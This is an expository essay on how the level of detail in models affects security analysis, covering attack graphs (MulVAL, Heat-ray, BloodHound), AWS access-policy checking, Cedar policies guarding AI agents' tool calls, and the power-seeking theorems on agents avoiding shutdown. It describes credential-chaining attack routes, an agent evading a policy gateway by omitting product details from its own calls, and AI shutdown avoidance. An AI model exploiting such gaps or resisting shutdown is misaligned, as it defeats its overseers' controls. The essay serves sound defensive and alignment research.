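The program applies the rules repeatedly until they yield no new facts. It never removes a fact, so if there are F possible facts, it must stop after at most F rounds. A state graph for the same facts may need a node for each of the 2^F possible sets of facts. In MulVAL, the most demanding rule mentions two machines, so a network of N machines needs at most about N² rule applications. In 2006, Ou and colleagues used this method on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory to generate attack graphs for simulated networks of 1,000 fully connected machines.

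The assumption is false of real attackers, who lose access when a service crashes or a password expires. But it can only make the model overestimate what an attacker can reach. The model starts with every fact that is true at the outset and never removes one. Whenever a real attacker takes a step, the model already contains the facts that the step requires, so it adds the results of that step too. If it never derives "the attacker runs code on the payroll server", no sequence of the listed attacks leads there.

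This argument works only if each rule requires facts to be present, never absent. Suppose an attack works only when no virus scanner is running. If the model starts with the fact "the scanner is running" and never deletes it, the attack can never happen in the model, even after a real attacker would have switched the scanner off. The modeller has to add a separate fact, "the scanner is off", which an earlier attack can make true. The model may then contain both facts, which can't both be true of a real machine, but a "cannot reach" result still holds.

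### Three machines, modelled both ways

Suppose an intruder can take over a firm's web server, which stores a password for the file server and the payroll server. Those two servers don't accept connections from each other. The payroll server holds an encrypted list of salaries and the file server holds the key, so the intruder needs control of both to read the salaries.

W, F and P stand for control of the web, file and payroll servers. The state graph starts with the intruder controlling none of them and leads to {W}. From there it branches to {W, F} and {W, P}, and both branches lead to {W, F, P}, where the intruder can read the salaries. It has five states and five steps, and its two routes to the salaries differ only in order. The fact graph has four derived facts: W, F, P and "the intruder reads the salaries". F and P each follow from W, and the last fact follows from F and P together.

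With 20 servers behind the web server instead of two, the state graph would have 2^20 + 1 = 1,048,577 states, while the fact graph would have 21 facts about control, one for each machine.

If the firm replaces the password with a single-use code, the intruder can enter the file server or the payroll server but not both, and the state {W, F, P} disappears. The fact graph does not change, because in that model the code remains available after it is used.

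| | Reusable password | One-time code |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 5 | 4 |
| Derived facts | 4 | 4 |
| Can the intruder read the salaries, by the state graph? | Yes | No |
| Can the intruder read the salaries, by the fact graph? | Yes | Yes (false alarm) |

The fact graph still correctly shows that the intruder can reach the file server and the payroll server individually. It can give a wrong result when a rule combines two gains that the intruder cannot have together. It also overstates what the intruder can do when one step of an attack destroys something that a later step needs, for example by crashing the service the intruder needed to continue.

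*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* makes this objection to models without loss and proposes an alternative that lies between them and model checking in both speed and expressive power. Ou and colleagues considered the objection less serious in 2006. They argued that almost every attack is caused by a faulty setting, and that an analyst looking for those settings can ignore most of the detail of how an attack unfolds. This is a good defence for administrators deciding what to repair, but a weaker one when the firm has deliberately added a safeguard, such as the one-time code, and wants the model to account for it. An analyst who doubts the warning about the salaries could check it by refinement in the style of Clarke and colleagues, using a state graph of only the three machines involved, which has four states.

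Missing facts are more serious than lost privileges. MulVAL could analyze 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in a public database. It had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter information, because the databases did not record precisely what an attacker could read or change. Lippmann and Ingols warn that some analysts find out which machines can connect by running a scanner from one address. This can severely underestimate how far an intruder could get, because a firewall may have thousands of rules, many of which concern other addresses or particular times of day. Refinement cannot restore a connection that the scan missed, just as it could not reveal Alice's forgotten forwarding rule.

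### Graphs of logins and administrator rights

An intruder may not need software flaws. When someone logs in to a Windows machine, the machine receives credentials that let it act for that person. An intruder who controls the machine can use those credentials on every other machine the person administers, collect the credentials of whoever is logged in there, and repeat the process. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) named this an identity snowball attack in *Heat-ray*.

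Their graph has three kinds of node (machines, accounts and security groups) and four kinds of edge:

- from a machine to an account that has logged in there;
- from an account to a group it belongs to;
- from an account to a machine it administers;
- from a group to a machine its members administer.

An edge means that whoever controls the first node can control the second. No step requires two privileges at once, so the combinations that caused the false alarm about the salaries cannot arise. A simple search that follows each edge once finds everything an intruder could reach.

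The researchers applied this to one large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 groups and about 4.5 million edges. They sampled 1,000 machines that somebody had logged in to during that time. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines. The published counts stop at 1,000 for confidentiality, so they don't show whether the intruder could have reached most of the network.

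The graph leaves out login times, which amounts to assuming that everyone will eventually log in to the same machines again. To check how much this exaggerates the danger, Dunagan and colleagues assumed the opposite, that credentials vanish as soon as they are issued and no login recurs outside the period covered by the data. From the median starting machine, an intruder could still reach over 700 others within a day and over 1,000 within four days. The coarser model was therefore adequate for deciding whether the organisation had a serious problem. However, it was not strictly an over-approximation, because an administrator who logged in somewhere new the following week would have added an edge missing from the data.

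BloodHound, released in 2016, made attack graphs widely available. It maps Active Directory, the Microsoft service through which most large companies manage accounts and access. According to *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021), BloodHound's core function is to find the shortest route from a given starting point to a domain administrator, an account with control over the whole network. A shorter route generally takes the attacker less time and is less likely to fail. Both attackers and defenders use BloodHound.

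*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about 70% of users had at least one route to the most privileged accounts and systems. Administrators create many of these routes during routine work, by granting rights too widely or by logging in to an ordinary computer with a powerful account.

### Too many paths to read

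Checking whether a route exists is easy at this level of detail, but listing every route may be impossible. Suppose 200 accounts belong to a support group, the group administers 30 servers, and a domain administrator has logged in to each server. The graph has 260 edges, but there are 200 × 30 = 6,000 routes from the support accounts to the domain administrator. Each further layer of machines can multiply the number again. Ou and colleagues had this problem on a real network of only 20 machines, where an earlier version of MulVAL that printed attack paths one by one produced an exponential number of them.

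Removing the group's rights over the 30 servers is a single change that breaks all the routes, and a reviewer can make it without reading 6,000 warnings. Heat-ray is designed to find such changes. It estimates the benefit of removing an edge by counting how many of the shortest paths in a sample cross it, and it learns from the administrator's earlier decisions which edges the organisation is likely to need. It then ranks single edges together with groups of edges that share a start or an end, because administrators often want to make one decision for the whole group.

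Over ten rounds of 900 proposals each, the researchers accepted a total of 1,745, using guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators. The work took less than three hours, most of it spent examining proposals. The number of sampled machines from which an intruder could reach over 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after the first round and to 41 after the tenth, a total fall of 96%. The first round needed only 78 changes, of which 9 removed administrator rights from large groups and 69 secured automated scripts that logged in to many machines with powerful accounts. These figures measure the graph after the proposed changes, and they come from one organisation.

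Obvious rules of thumb did much worse than Heat-ray with the same number of proposals. One ranked groups by the number of members multiplied by the number of machines they administered. It found 167 groups that could lose their rights, compared with Heat-ray's 160, but left far more machines dangerous. Another let each powerful account log in on only one machine.

| Changes made | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that still lead to over 1,000 others |
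|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Limit where powerful accounts log in | Over 776 |
| Remove rights from the highest-ranked groups | Over 503 |
| Both of these | Over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

Heat-ray's advantage is that it considers where an edge lies in the whole graph. A group with many members and many machines may matter little if every intruder can take another route.

Grouping warnings by the edge whose removal would eliminate them gives reviewers less to read without making the model coarser. The nodes and edges stay the same, so a result of "cannot reach" is as reliable as before. Grouping also reduces the work caused by false alarms. If a firewall in fact blocks half of the 6,000 routes, a reviewer who can safely remove the group's rights need not work out which half. The reviewer has to investigate individual routes only if somebody needs those rights. Cutting off the list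 after the top few hundred proposals is less safe because routes that avoid all of those edges remain open. The administrator should therefore search the full graph again after each round.

Choosing the edges can still be hard. For one starting point and one target, the smallest set of edges whose removal separates them is a minimum cut, which standard algorithms find quickly if the administrator may remove any edge and all are equally easy to remove. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that, in practice, even deciding whether an edge is safe to block may require an audit. The paper studies how a defender can make the attacker's shortest route as long as possible with a limited number of changes. This problem is NP-hard in general, but the structure of Active Directory graphs allows faster methods.

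Ngo involves the administrator in the search. In one method, a program shows the administrator a complete attack path and asks which edge to remove. The program then chooses another path that is still open, and tries to cut off the target with as few questions as possible. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so Ngo uses approximate methods for large networks.

Another of Ngo's methods takes a decision about one edge and applies it to every edge with the same recorded features. This requires even fewer questions, but it merges cases that may differ. Two support groups can have the same recorded features even though only one needs its rights. Heat-ray's learning component had a similar difficulty. It misjudged an average of 19.7% of the decisions held back from its training, partly because the training examples gave too little weight to large groups. Such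 errors leave the attack graph sound, but they can lead the program to recommend removing access that people need or to rank a dangerous edge too low for anyone to notice.

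## Summaries of cloud access policies

Reviewers have a similar problem on a smaller scale when they check a single access policy. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, attach a policy to each store of data, listing statements that allow or deny requests. A request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it, so a reader cannot judge one statement without checking all the others. In December 2019, AWS launched IAM (Identity and Access Management) Access Analyzer, which shows customers who outside their organisation can reach their data. Its level of detail depends on the policy under review, because it distinguishes only the accounts, networks and other values that appear in the policy.

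### Turning a policy into a formula

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), describe Zelkova, the program on which the service relies. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula with variables for the caller, the action, the resource and any conditions, such as the caller's network. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the allow statements and D₁, D₂ and so on are the deny statements, the formula is

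(A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …).

One example compares two access policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova compares the policies with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Here the solver searches for a request that X allows and Y denies. None exists, so X is no more permissive than Y. The reverse is not true, because Y lets strangers read the class roster and the answers, which X does not.

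A customer can use the same method to check whether a policy obeys a rule. Suppose people should be able to read files only from the university's network. The customer writes the most permissive policy that obeys this rule, which allows file reads only from that network and every other action from anywhere. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy is no more permissive than this one.

Wildcards in names make these comparisons PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle. The greater difficulty is that customers have to write the questions in formal terms and think of the right ones, so they will not check who can read a file they have forgotten about, such as the class roster.

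### Searching from broad to narrow

*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) replaces the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?" The answer is a set of findings, each describing a group of requests.

Suppose a firm's policy for its payroll files admits anyone on the office network, N, and one partner account, P, from anywhere. The summary "anyone from anywhere" is sound, because it covers all the access the policy permits, but it would falsely warn the firm that the files are open to everyone. A list of every permitted pair of account and address would be exact but too long to read. IPv6 has 2^128 possible addresses, so the partner alone accounts for about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs. The firm needs only two findings, "anyone on N" and "P from anywhere".

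To summarize a policy, the method first collects the values that the policy mentions. The network can be "N" or "any", and the account can be "P" or "any", which makes four possible findings. The method then tests the findings from broad to narrow. For each one, Zelkova checks whether the policy allows some request that fits that finding but none of the narrower ones. If it does, the method reports the finding. Otherwise, it discards the finding and tries the next narrower ones, skipping any that a reported finding already covers.

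1. "Anyone from anywhere": a request that fits none of the narrower findings must come from an account other than P on a network other than N. The policy allows no such request, so the method discards this finding.
2. "Anyone on N": the policy allows accounts other than P on N, so the method reports this finding.
3. "P from anywhere": the policy allows P on networks other than N, so the method reports this finding too.

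The method never tests the fourth possibility, "P on N", which both reported findings cover.

The method discards a broad finding only when narrower findings cover every allowed request in it. Backes and colleagues use this to prove that the final findings together cover everything the policy allows, or γ(p) ⊆ γ(Σ), where γ(p) is the set of requests that policy p allows and γ(Σ) is the set that the findings cover. A customer who is content with every finding can therefore be content with the whole policy. The proof also shows that no finding in the set is redundant. The method adds detail wherever narrower findings would cover the same access, whereas counterexample-guided refinement adds it where a warning proves false.

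Starting with broad findings also keeps the summary short. A simpler method would sort requests into non-overlapping categories, such as "P on N", "P elsewhere" and "others on N", and report every category that contains an allowed request. If a policy admitted anyone on any of ten networks, and any of ten partners from anywhere, the customer would have to read 120 categories. The search from broad to narrow gives 20 findings, one for each network and each partner.

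### Precise findings can still include denied requests

Suppose the firm adds a statement that denies every request from its guest network, M. The method can now describe a network as "M", but it still reports the same two findings. "P from anywhere" includes P on M, which the policy denies. The method keeps this finding because it also includes P on networks that the policy never mentions, and no narrower finding covers those. The method cannot express "anywhere except M". Backes and colleagues note the same effect in their own example.

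Each finding contains requests that the policy allows, so neither is a false alarm. But the summary is the same with or without the block on M, so the firm cannot use it to confirm that the block works. The firm would have to query Zelkova directly to check whether the policy allows any request from M.

Values taken from a policy can also be too fine-grained. One AWS definition of "public" access starts by extracting the accounts, networks and users that a policy trusts, on the assumption that there should be only a few. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) warns that a policy may look public if each internet address counts as a separate trusted entity. An office with a block of 65,536 addresses would count as 65,536 entities, although the customer thinks of it as one place.

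Backes and colleagues tested their method on policies that customers were using. They chose 1,387 at random and excluded the 1,222 that had fewer than ten possible findings, because they wanted difficult cases. The remaining 165 policies ranged from 56 to 810 lines. All but one took less than 430 milliseconds per finding, and the exception took about 2.3 seconds. For 85% of the policies, the method reported at most half of the possible findings, and for 64% it reported at most a fifth.

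The results do not include the number of findings per policy. A fifth of the findings could mean 2 out of 10 or 200 out of 1,000, and few customers would read 200 carefully. The evaluation measured only speed and compression, so it also doesn't show whether customers who read the summaries noticed more of their mistakes.

### Ignored conditions and chained roles

According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, Access Analyzer considers only policy conditions that outsiders cannot directly influence or that otherwise affect authorisation. Ignoring the others makes sense because a condition that anyone can satisfy offers no protection. For example, if a policy admits any program that calls itself "payroll-app", an attacker only has to use that name.

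Ignoring a condition in an allow statement makes the model coarser but keeps it sound, while ignoring one in a deny statement can make it unsound. For example, if a statement denies requests from M and the model drops "from M", the model treats every request as denied and misses access that the real policy allows. A sound model has to drop the whole deny statement instead.

The service also has no information about the users and roles inside the partner's account. It reports "P from anywhere" even if nobody there can currently use the access, since the partner's administrator could change that. When it cannot determine whether a statement admits an outsider, it reports a finding that may be a false alarm rather than risk missing real access. However, it does not report access by AWS's own services, so those services could still have access when a customer has no findings.

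Many findings are correct but describe access the customer wants, such as a public store of images for a website. AWS suggests writing archive rules, which automatically archive such findings. A rule that is too broad will also hide mistakes that resemble the approved case.

A more serious gap comes from the "zone of trust", which AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* defines as the account or organisation that the customer chooses to analyse. The external analysis treats all sharing inside this zone as safe. Suppose the payroll store lets an internal role, R, read its files. A role is an identity with its own permissions that others can take on temporarily. If R's policy lets the partner take on R, the partner can read the payroll files too. The analyser reports that an outsider can take on R, but it reports nothing for the payroll store, because R is inside the zone. Somebody has to read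 the two policies together to notice that the partner can reach the payroll files.

An intruder may also be able to change the policies. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, consider an administrator who can create and edit other roles but not their own, and who may still be able to create a more powerful role and take it on. The paper's program searches for such sequences and can find attacks of up to five steps in under a minute in accounts with hundreds of resources.

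Their model includes rewriting a role's permissions but leaves out the new policy's text, because they assume an attacker would write the most permissive policy possible. They could not assume, as MulVAL's builders did, that attackers never lose a privilege, because a new policy may deny something the old one allowed, and an attacker may accept that loss to gain something else.

### Access within an organisation

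AWS (2025) has since extended Access Analyzer to insiders. Each day, it checks which users and roles in an organisation can reach the data stores the customer has selected. The result depends on several policies, including those on the data and the caller's role, and any rules for the whole organisation.

*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is unsound to analyse each policy separately and combine the answers. In the paper's example, a role called Ace in account 111 requests read access to a data store called Photo in account 222.

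| Photo's policy admits | Ace's policy allows | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Account 111 | Nothing | Denied |
| Nobody | Reading Photo | Denied |
| Account 111 | Reading Photo | Allowed |

Photo's policy names account 111 but not Ace, so Zelkova on its own reports that the policy does not admit Ace. But account 111 can pass its access on to its roles, so an analyst who required both policies to admit Ace would be right in the first two cases and miss the access in the third. The new model therefore checks Photo's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. It allows the request if Ace's own policy allows it and at least one of these checks succeeds.

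Barnett and colleagues also had to choose a level of detail for this model. The program that makes the real decisions handles about a billion requests a second, and its optimised code is hard to analyse. The public documentation is easier to follow, but it matches the code too loosely for anyone to test a model based on it, so the team followed the order of decisions in the code and left the contents of each policy to Zelkova.

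They then ran about 1,500 test cases covering different combinations of policy types and outcomes, and the model agreed with the real program on all of them. A second program, which they wrote from the documentation, missed two unusual cases, so AWS changed the documentation. Tests like these can expose an omission if at least one case depends on the missing detail.

The service reports a separate insider finding for each user or role that can reach each selected store. If 500 roles can each reach 20 stores, the customer gets 10,000 findings. AWS does not offer the analysis to organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

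### Policies for AI agents' tool calls

AWS now uses similar methods for AI agents, as several research systems do. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against policies. Customers write these policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar excludes loops and stateful operations, which makes its policies easier to analyse.

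The analysis looks for policies that allow everything, conflict with one another or contain impossible conditions, such as requiring a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may give bulk discounts except on limited editions, and an edit narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The edit loosens the policy even though it adds a condition, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies. The analysis reports "more permissive" for the discount tool and "equivalent" for the refund tool. This summary is very coarse, with one line for each kind of caller and tool, but it shows the reviewer where to look.

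Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, proved that five analyses of Cedar policies are sound and complete, assuming the solver is correct. If a policy can violate the property being checked, the analysis finds a request that shows the violation, and every request it reports is a real violation. Zelkova is sound but not complete. Cousot's point that every automatic tool must sometimes fail applies to programs in general, but Cedar's designers limited the language so that a solver can answer these questions. As with the Unix command cat, the precision comes from the design of the system. On eight example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the analyses found possible mistakes in three.

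Even an exact analysis of a policy cannot establish that its author wrote the right rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a firm that lets only John process refunds, and only refunds of $500 or less. Its sample policy requires `amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. A check for contradictions or overly broad permissions would not catch this error. Comparing the policy with a correct version would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to write the correct version. The limit also applies to each call separately, so an agent acting for John could issue twenty refunds of $499.

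The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it, and it must rely on their contents. In another of AWS's examples, platinum customers get a discount on large orders, except on limited editions and seasonal specials. The customer's tier comes from an identity token that the language model cannot alter, but the product types come from the language model's own call. If that call leaves out "limited edition", the policy allows it, and the discount goes through unless the tool itself checks what the customer is buying. Access Analyzer ignores conditions that an outsider can directly influence. By the same standard, a sound formal model of this agent would have to assume that the agent can discount limited editions.

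## The power-seeking theorems and the choice of states

An analyst using an attack graph or a policy checker has to name the harm in advance, such as payroll data reaching a partner. Some researchers want to predict what an AI agent will do without knowing its goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that capable agents with many different final goals would take some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help with almost any goal. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned part of it into mathematics by counting how many possible goals favour each of an agent's options. This count depends on which situations the analyst models as separate states. Adding correct detail to the model can therefore reverse the conclusion, whereas adding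 it to a sound attack graph can only remove false alarms.

### A robot with an off switch

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor with three rooms, A, B and C. From the corridor, it chooses one room to enter, and the door locks behind it.

Turner and colleagues describe situations like this as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a finite set of states (here Start, Off, Corridor, A, B and C), a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The next state may depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next.

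A reward function R assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total discounted reward.

The analyst does not know R, so Turner and colleagues average over many reward functions:

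POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted total reward the agent can collect from state s onwards under R, and E is the average over the analyst's chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor in front converts a total over many steps to the scale of a single reward.

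Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In Off, the robot collects the same reward forever, so the POWER of Off is the average of one draw, 1/2. In Corridor, the robot can choose the best of three rooms, and the highest of three draws averages 3/4. The highest of n draws averages n/(n + 1). POWER therefore measures how good the agent's best available future is on average, whereas empowerment measures how much information the agent's actions carry about its later situation.

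### Counting rearranged rewards

When γ is near 1, the robot spends so long in its end state that the reward for passing through the corridor hardly matters. Switching off is then the best move only if Off has the highest of the four end-state rewards. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so the corridor is the better move for 3/4 of reward draws. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward would matter, and each move would be best for half of the draws.

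The fraction 3/4 does not depend on the uniform distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Off has the 9 in six of these assignments, and a room has it in the other 18. Swaps give the same result. Swapping Off's reward with that of A, B or C turns each of the six assignments into three new ones in which the corridor is the better choice, and no two of the six lead to the same new assignment.

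Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. In their theorems, "most" reward functions favour one of the two moves if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the other. This definition counts rearrangements, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

The theorems also require certain symmetries. One theorem holds for every discount rate, but only if relabelling some states can turn everything the agent could do after one action into something it could do after the other, step by step. The robot example doesn't meet this condition because the robot needs an extra step to reach a room than to reach Off. A second theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It compares only the places where an agent can end up, including cycles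 it can repeat forever. This theorem applies to the robot because Off can be matched with room A, leaving rooms B and C over.

The argument about shutdown is that many MDPs represent it as a single state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can reach many other lasting situations. In the game Pac-Man, an immediate collision with a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour survival, even though most are nothing like the game's usual score.

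A state can have high POWER and still be a detour for most reward functions, as Turner and colleagues show with an example. This can happen because POWER is an average over reward functions, so a few that gain a lot from a state can outweigh many that lose a little.

### Splitting and merging end states

Suppose the robot picks one of nine messages while it shuts down, and its screen keeps showing that message after it is off. The model so far ignores the message. If the state includes it, switching off can lead to nine end states and entering the corridor can lead to three, so the highest of the twelve rewards belongs to a room only a quarter of the time. If the model instead merges the three rooms into one state, "in a room", each move leads to one end state, and "in a room" has the higher reward half the time.

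| What the model records | End states after switching off | End states after the corridor | Share of draws that favour the corridor | POWER while shutting down | POWER in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, and each room | 1 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Off with its message, and each room | 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 9/10 | 3/4 |
| Off, and "in a room" | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The robot is the same in every row, and all three models are sound. Each correctly shows that the robot can either switch itself off or reach a room. Refinement in the style of Clarke and colleagues would give no reason to prefer one model over another, because none contains a route that the robot could not take.

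The nine messages count as nine options only if two conditions hold. First, the robot has to choose the message. If a random-number generator chooses, switching off gives the robot an average of nine rewards, which is usually close to 1/2 and seldom higher than the best reward from three rooms. The corridor is then better in 31/36 of draws, or about 86%. Second, the messages must be able to have different rewards. If all nine always have the same reward, the share of draws in which the corridor is better returns to 3/4.

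### The action log

The commenter ofer raised a general form of this problem in an online discussion of Turner's work. Suppose an agent records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the graph becomes a tree that branches in the same way everywhere. If the tree is endless and the rewards are independent, every state has the same POWER.

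Suppose the robot sends one of three signals at every step after its first move, even when it is off, and each signal is recorded in a log. In the corridor, the signal also picks the room. Elsewhere it has no other effect. After ten signals, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible logs if the robot switched itself off, and equally many if it entered the corridor. Each log is now a separate state with its own reward, so each first move is best for half of all reward draws. This removes the tendency to avoid shutdown, even though the log affects nothing else.

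Turner accepted the calculation but denied that modellers may choose the states as they please. Once an agent's designers decide how it receives observations and how its outputs become actions, the environment determines which observation follows which action. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, this defines the MDP. Turner replied that counting Pac-Man's death as "5 googolplex" different states makes a false factual claim about the agent's encoding. Turner agreed that if the claim were true, most reward functions would favour immediate death.

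Turner also questioned the log itself, because it keeps recording a robot's choices after an explosion has destroyed the robot, which a security camera could not do. ofer suggested picturing the robot as shut in a small box instead, where it can still act but has no influence outside. The log also need not be a separate device. If a deterministic world's past can be worked out from its present, its state already contains a record of the agent's actions, except where two actions have identical effects.

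Adam Shimi accepted that the encodings determine the MDP, but pointed out that choosing them is a modelling decision. A designer could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, death and "live happily ever after". Avoiding the ghost would no longer count as seeking power. Another commenter doubted that one way of grouping states would suit every task. The same issue arises with the boundary between agent and environment, which the theory of Cartesian frames makes an explicit part of the model. Shimi thought the problem was limited in practice, because designers want a model simple enough to use and detailed enough for the agent to perform well, and the models that meet both demands may mostly lead to the same conclusions about power.

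Turner's reply is convincing for a finished agent that observes its whole environment. If the robot's sensors do not register the message on its screen, an analyst should not model it as having nine end states. But anyone forecasting the behaviour of agents that do not exist yet must also forecast their encodings. Turner accepts this, and treats beliefs about the agent's design as one input to the prediction.

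The choice of encoding also does not determine the rewards. A robot's camera may distinguish all nine messages even though no goal anyone would give the robot depends on them. In the same discussion, Turner showed that if the analyst keeps the original reward distribution when adding the log, every reward function ignores the log and the robot again prefers the corridor in 3/4 of draws. The tendency disappears only if the analyst also draws a new, independent reward for every log. The idea that a log with no influence could abolish instrumental convergence seemed absurd to ofer, who proposed giving more weight to goals with short descriptions. Turner was not sure this would restore the tendency, since some simple goals do depend on the log.

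The calculation by ofer shows that a list of states cannot support a prediction on its own. The analyst also needs a distribution of goals over those states, and has to change both when changing the level of detail.

### Goals over states and goals over histories

Turner later examined how the tendency changes with the type of outcome an agent's goal ranks. In Turner's example, an agent sees a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control.

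In a version with four pixels and ten steps, the agent has nine actions left after its first. An agent that keeps control can produce 4^9 = 262,144 sequences of images, whereas a dead one sees only one. A goal that ranks whole sequences of images therefore favours survival in 262,144 of every 262,145 rearrangements.

An MDP reward function has less freedom, because it values each state separately. If the agent stays in its final state forever and maximises average reward, only the final image matters. With four pixels, an agent that survives has at most 16 possible final images, compared with one for an agent that dies. Survival is still favoured, but in at most 16 of every 17 rearrangements.

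Finally, a goal might rank sequences of both actions and images. A dead agent's actions don't change what it sees, but they still distinguish one sequence from another. Each side then has 262,144 outcomes, so no tendency remains. Turner compares the optimal behaviour for most such goals to random twitching.

| What the goal ranks | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Tendency to survive |
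|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of images | 1 | 262,144 | Strong |
| States, here the final image | 1 | At most 16 | Moderate |
| Sequences of actions and images | 262,144 | 262,144 | None |

Adding detail thus strengthens the tendency at first and then removes it. Recording the intermediate images strengthens it because only a surviving agent can create the added differences. Once actions are also recorded, whether directly or through an action log in the state, an agent that has been switched off gains just as many differences, and the tendency disappears. Before adding a variable to the state, an analyst can therefore ask whether a switched-off agent could still control it.

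### Agents that are not optimal

Real training seldom produces an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a condition called retargetability, which applies to any procedure whose choices depend on adjustable parameters, such as the rewards used in training. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameters can turn every choice of the first set into a choice of the second. If n rearrangements do this without ever producing the same parameter setting twice, at least n times as many parameter settings lead to the second set as to the first.

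For the robot, swapping the reward of Off with that of each room gives n = 3 and the same 3/4 as before, but the robot no longer has to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for a learning algorithm that tries actions at random and then uses the one that seemed best. They predict no such tendency for a procedure that always picks the same action, which is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theory with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. A learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room. No choice of rewards for the game's items can make it train a player that leaves, so it is not retargetable away from that room. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can be retargeted by changing the rewards. If it trains a player to stay for the key in the first room, swapping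 the values of the key and a sword elsewhere makes it train a player that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so show stronger tendencies.

In the same game, the result depends heavily on which outcomes the analyst counts. Suppose that four of the player's five starting actions lead to death and only "down" leads to survival. If the procedure attaches rewards to actions, at least four times as many settings favour a fatal action as favour "down". If it attaches rewards to final situations, most settings favour "down", because a living player can reach more final situations. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice, since people usually want an agent to bring about some result.

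### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training by defining an agent's training-compatible goals as all the reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted two goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

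Suppose the agent then enters a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. Rearranging the rewards of unfamiliar states does not change the behaviour that training rewarded, so every rearrangement is still compatible with training and the swapping argument applies again. Krakovna and Kramar prove that the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, where n is the number of suitable states that the agent can reach and keep revisiting. For the robot's three rooms, the lower bound is 3/4.

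In their model, an agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas the robot collected the reward of Off at every step. This difference makes the number of end states almost irrelevant to whether switching off is best. With γ = 0.99 and rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a single reward from Off rarely exceeds the total from many steps in a room. Switching off is then best in only about one draw in 19 million. Even if the robot can choose among nine messages, the share stays below one in 100,000.

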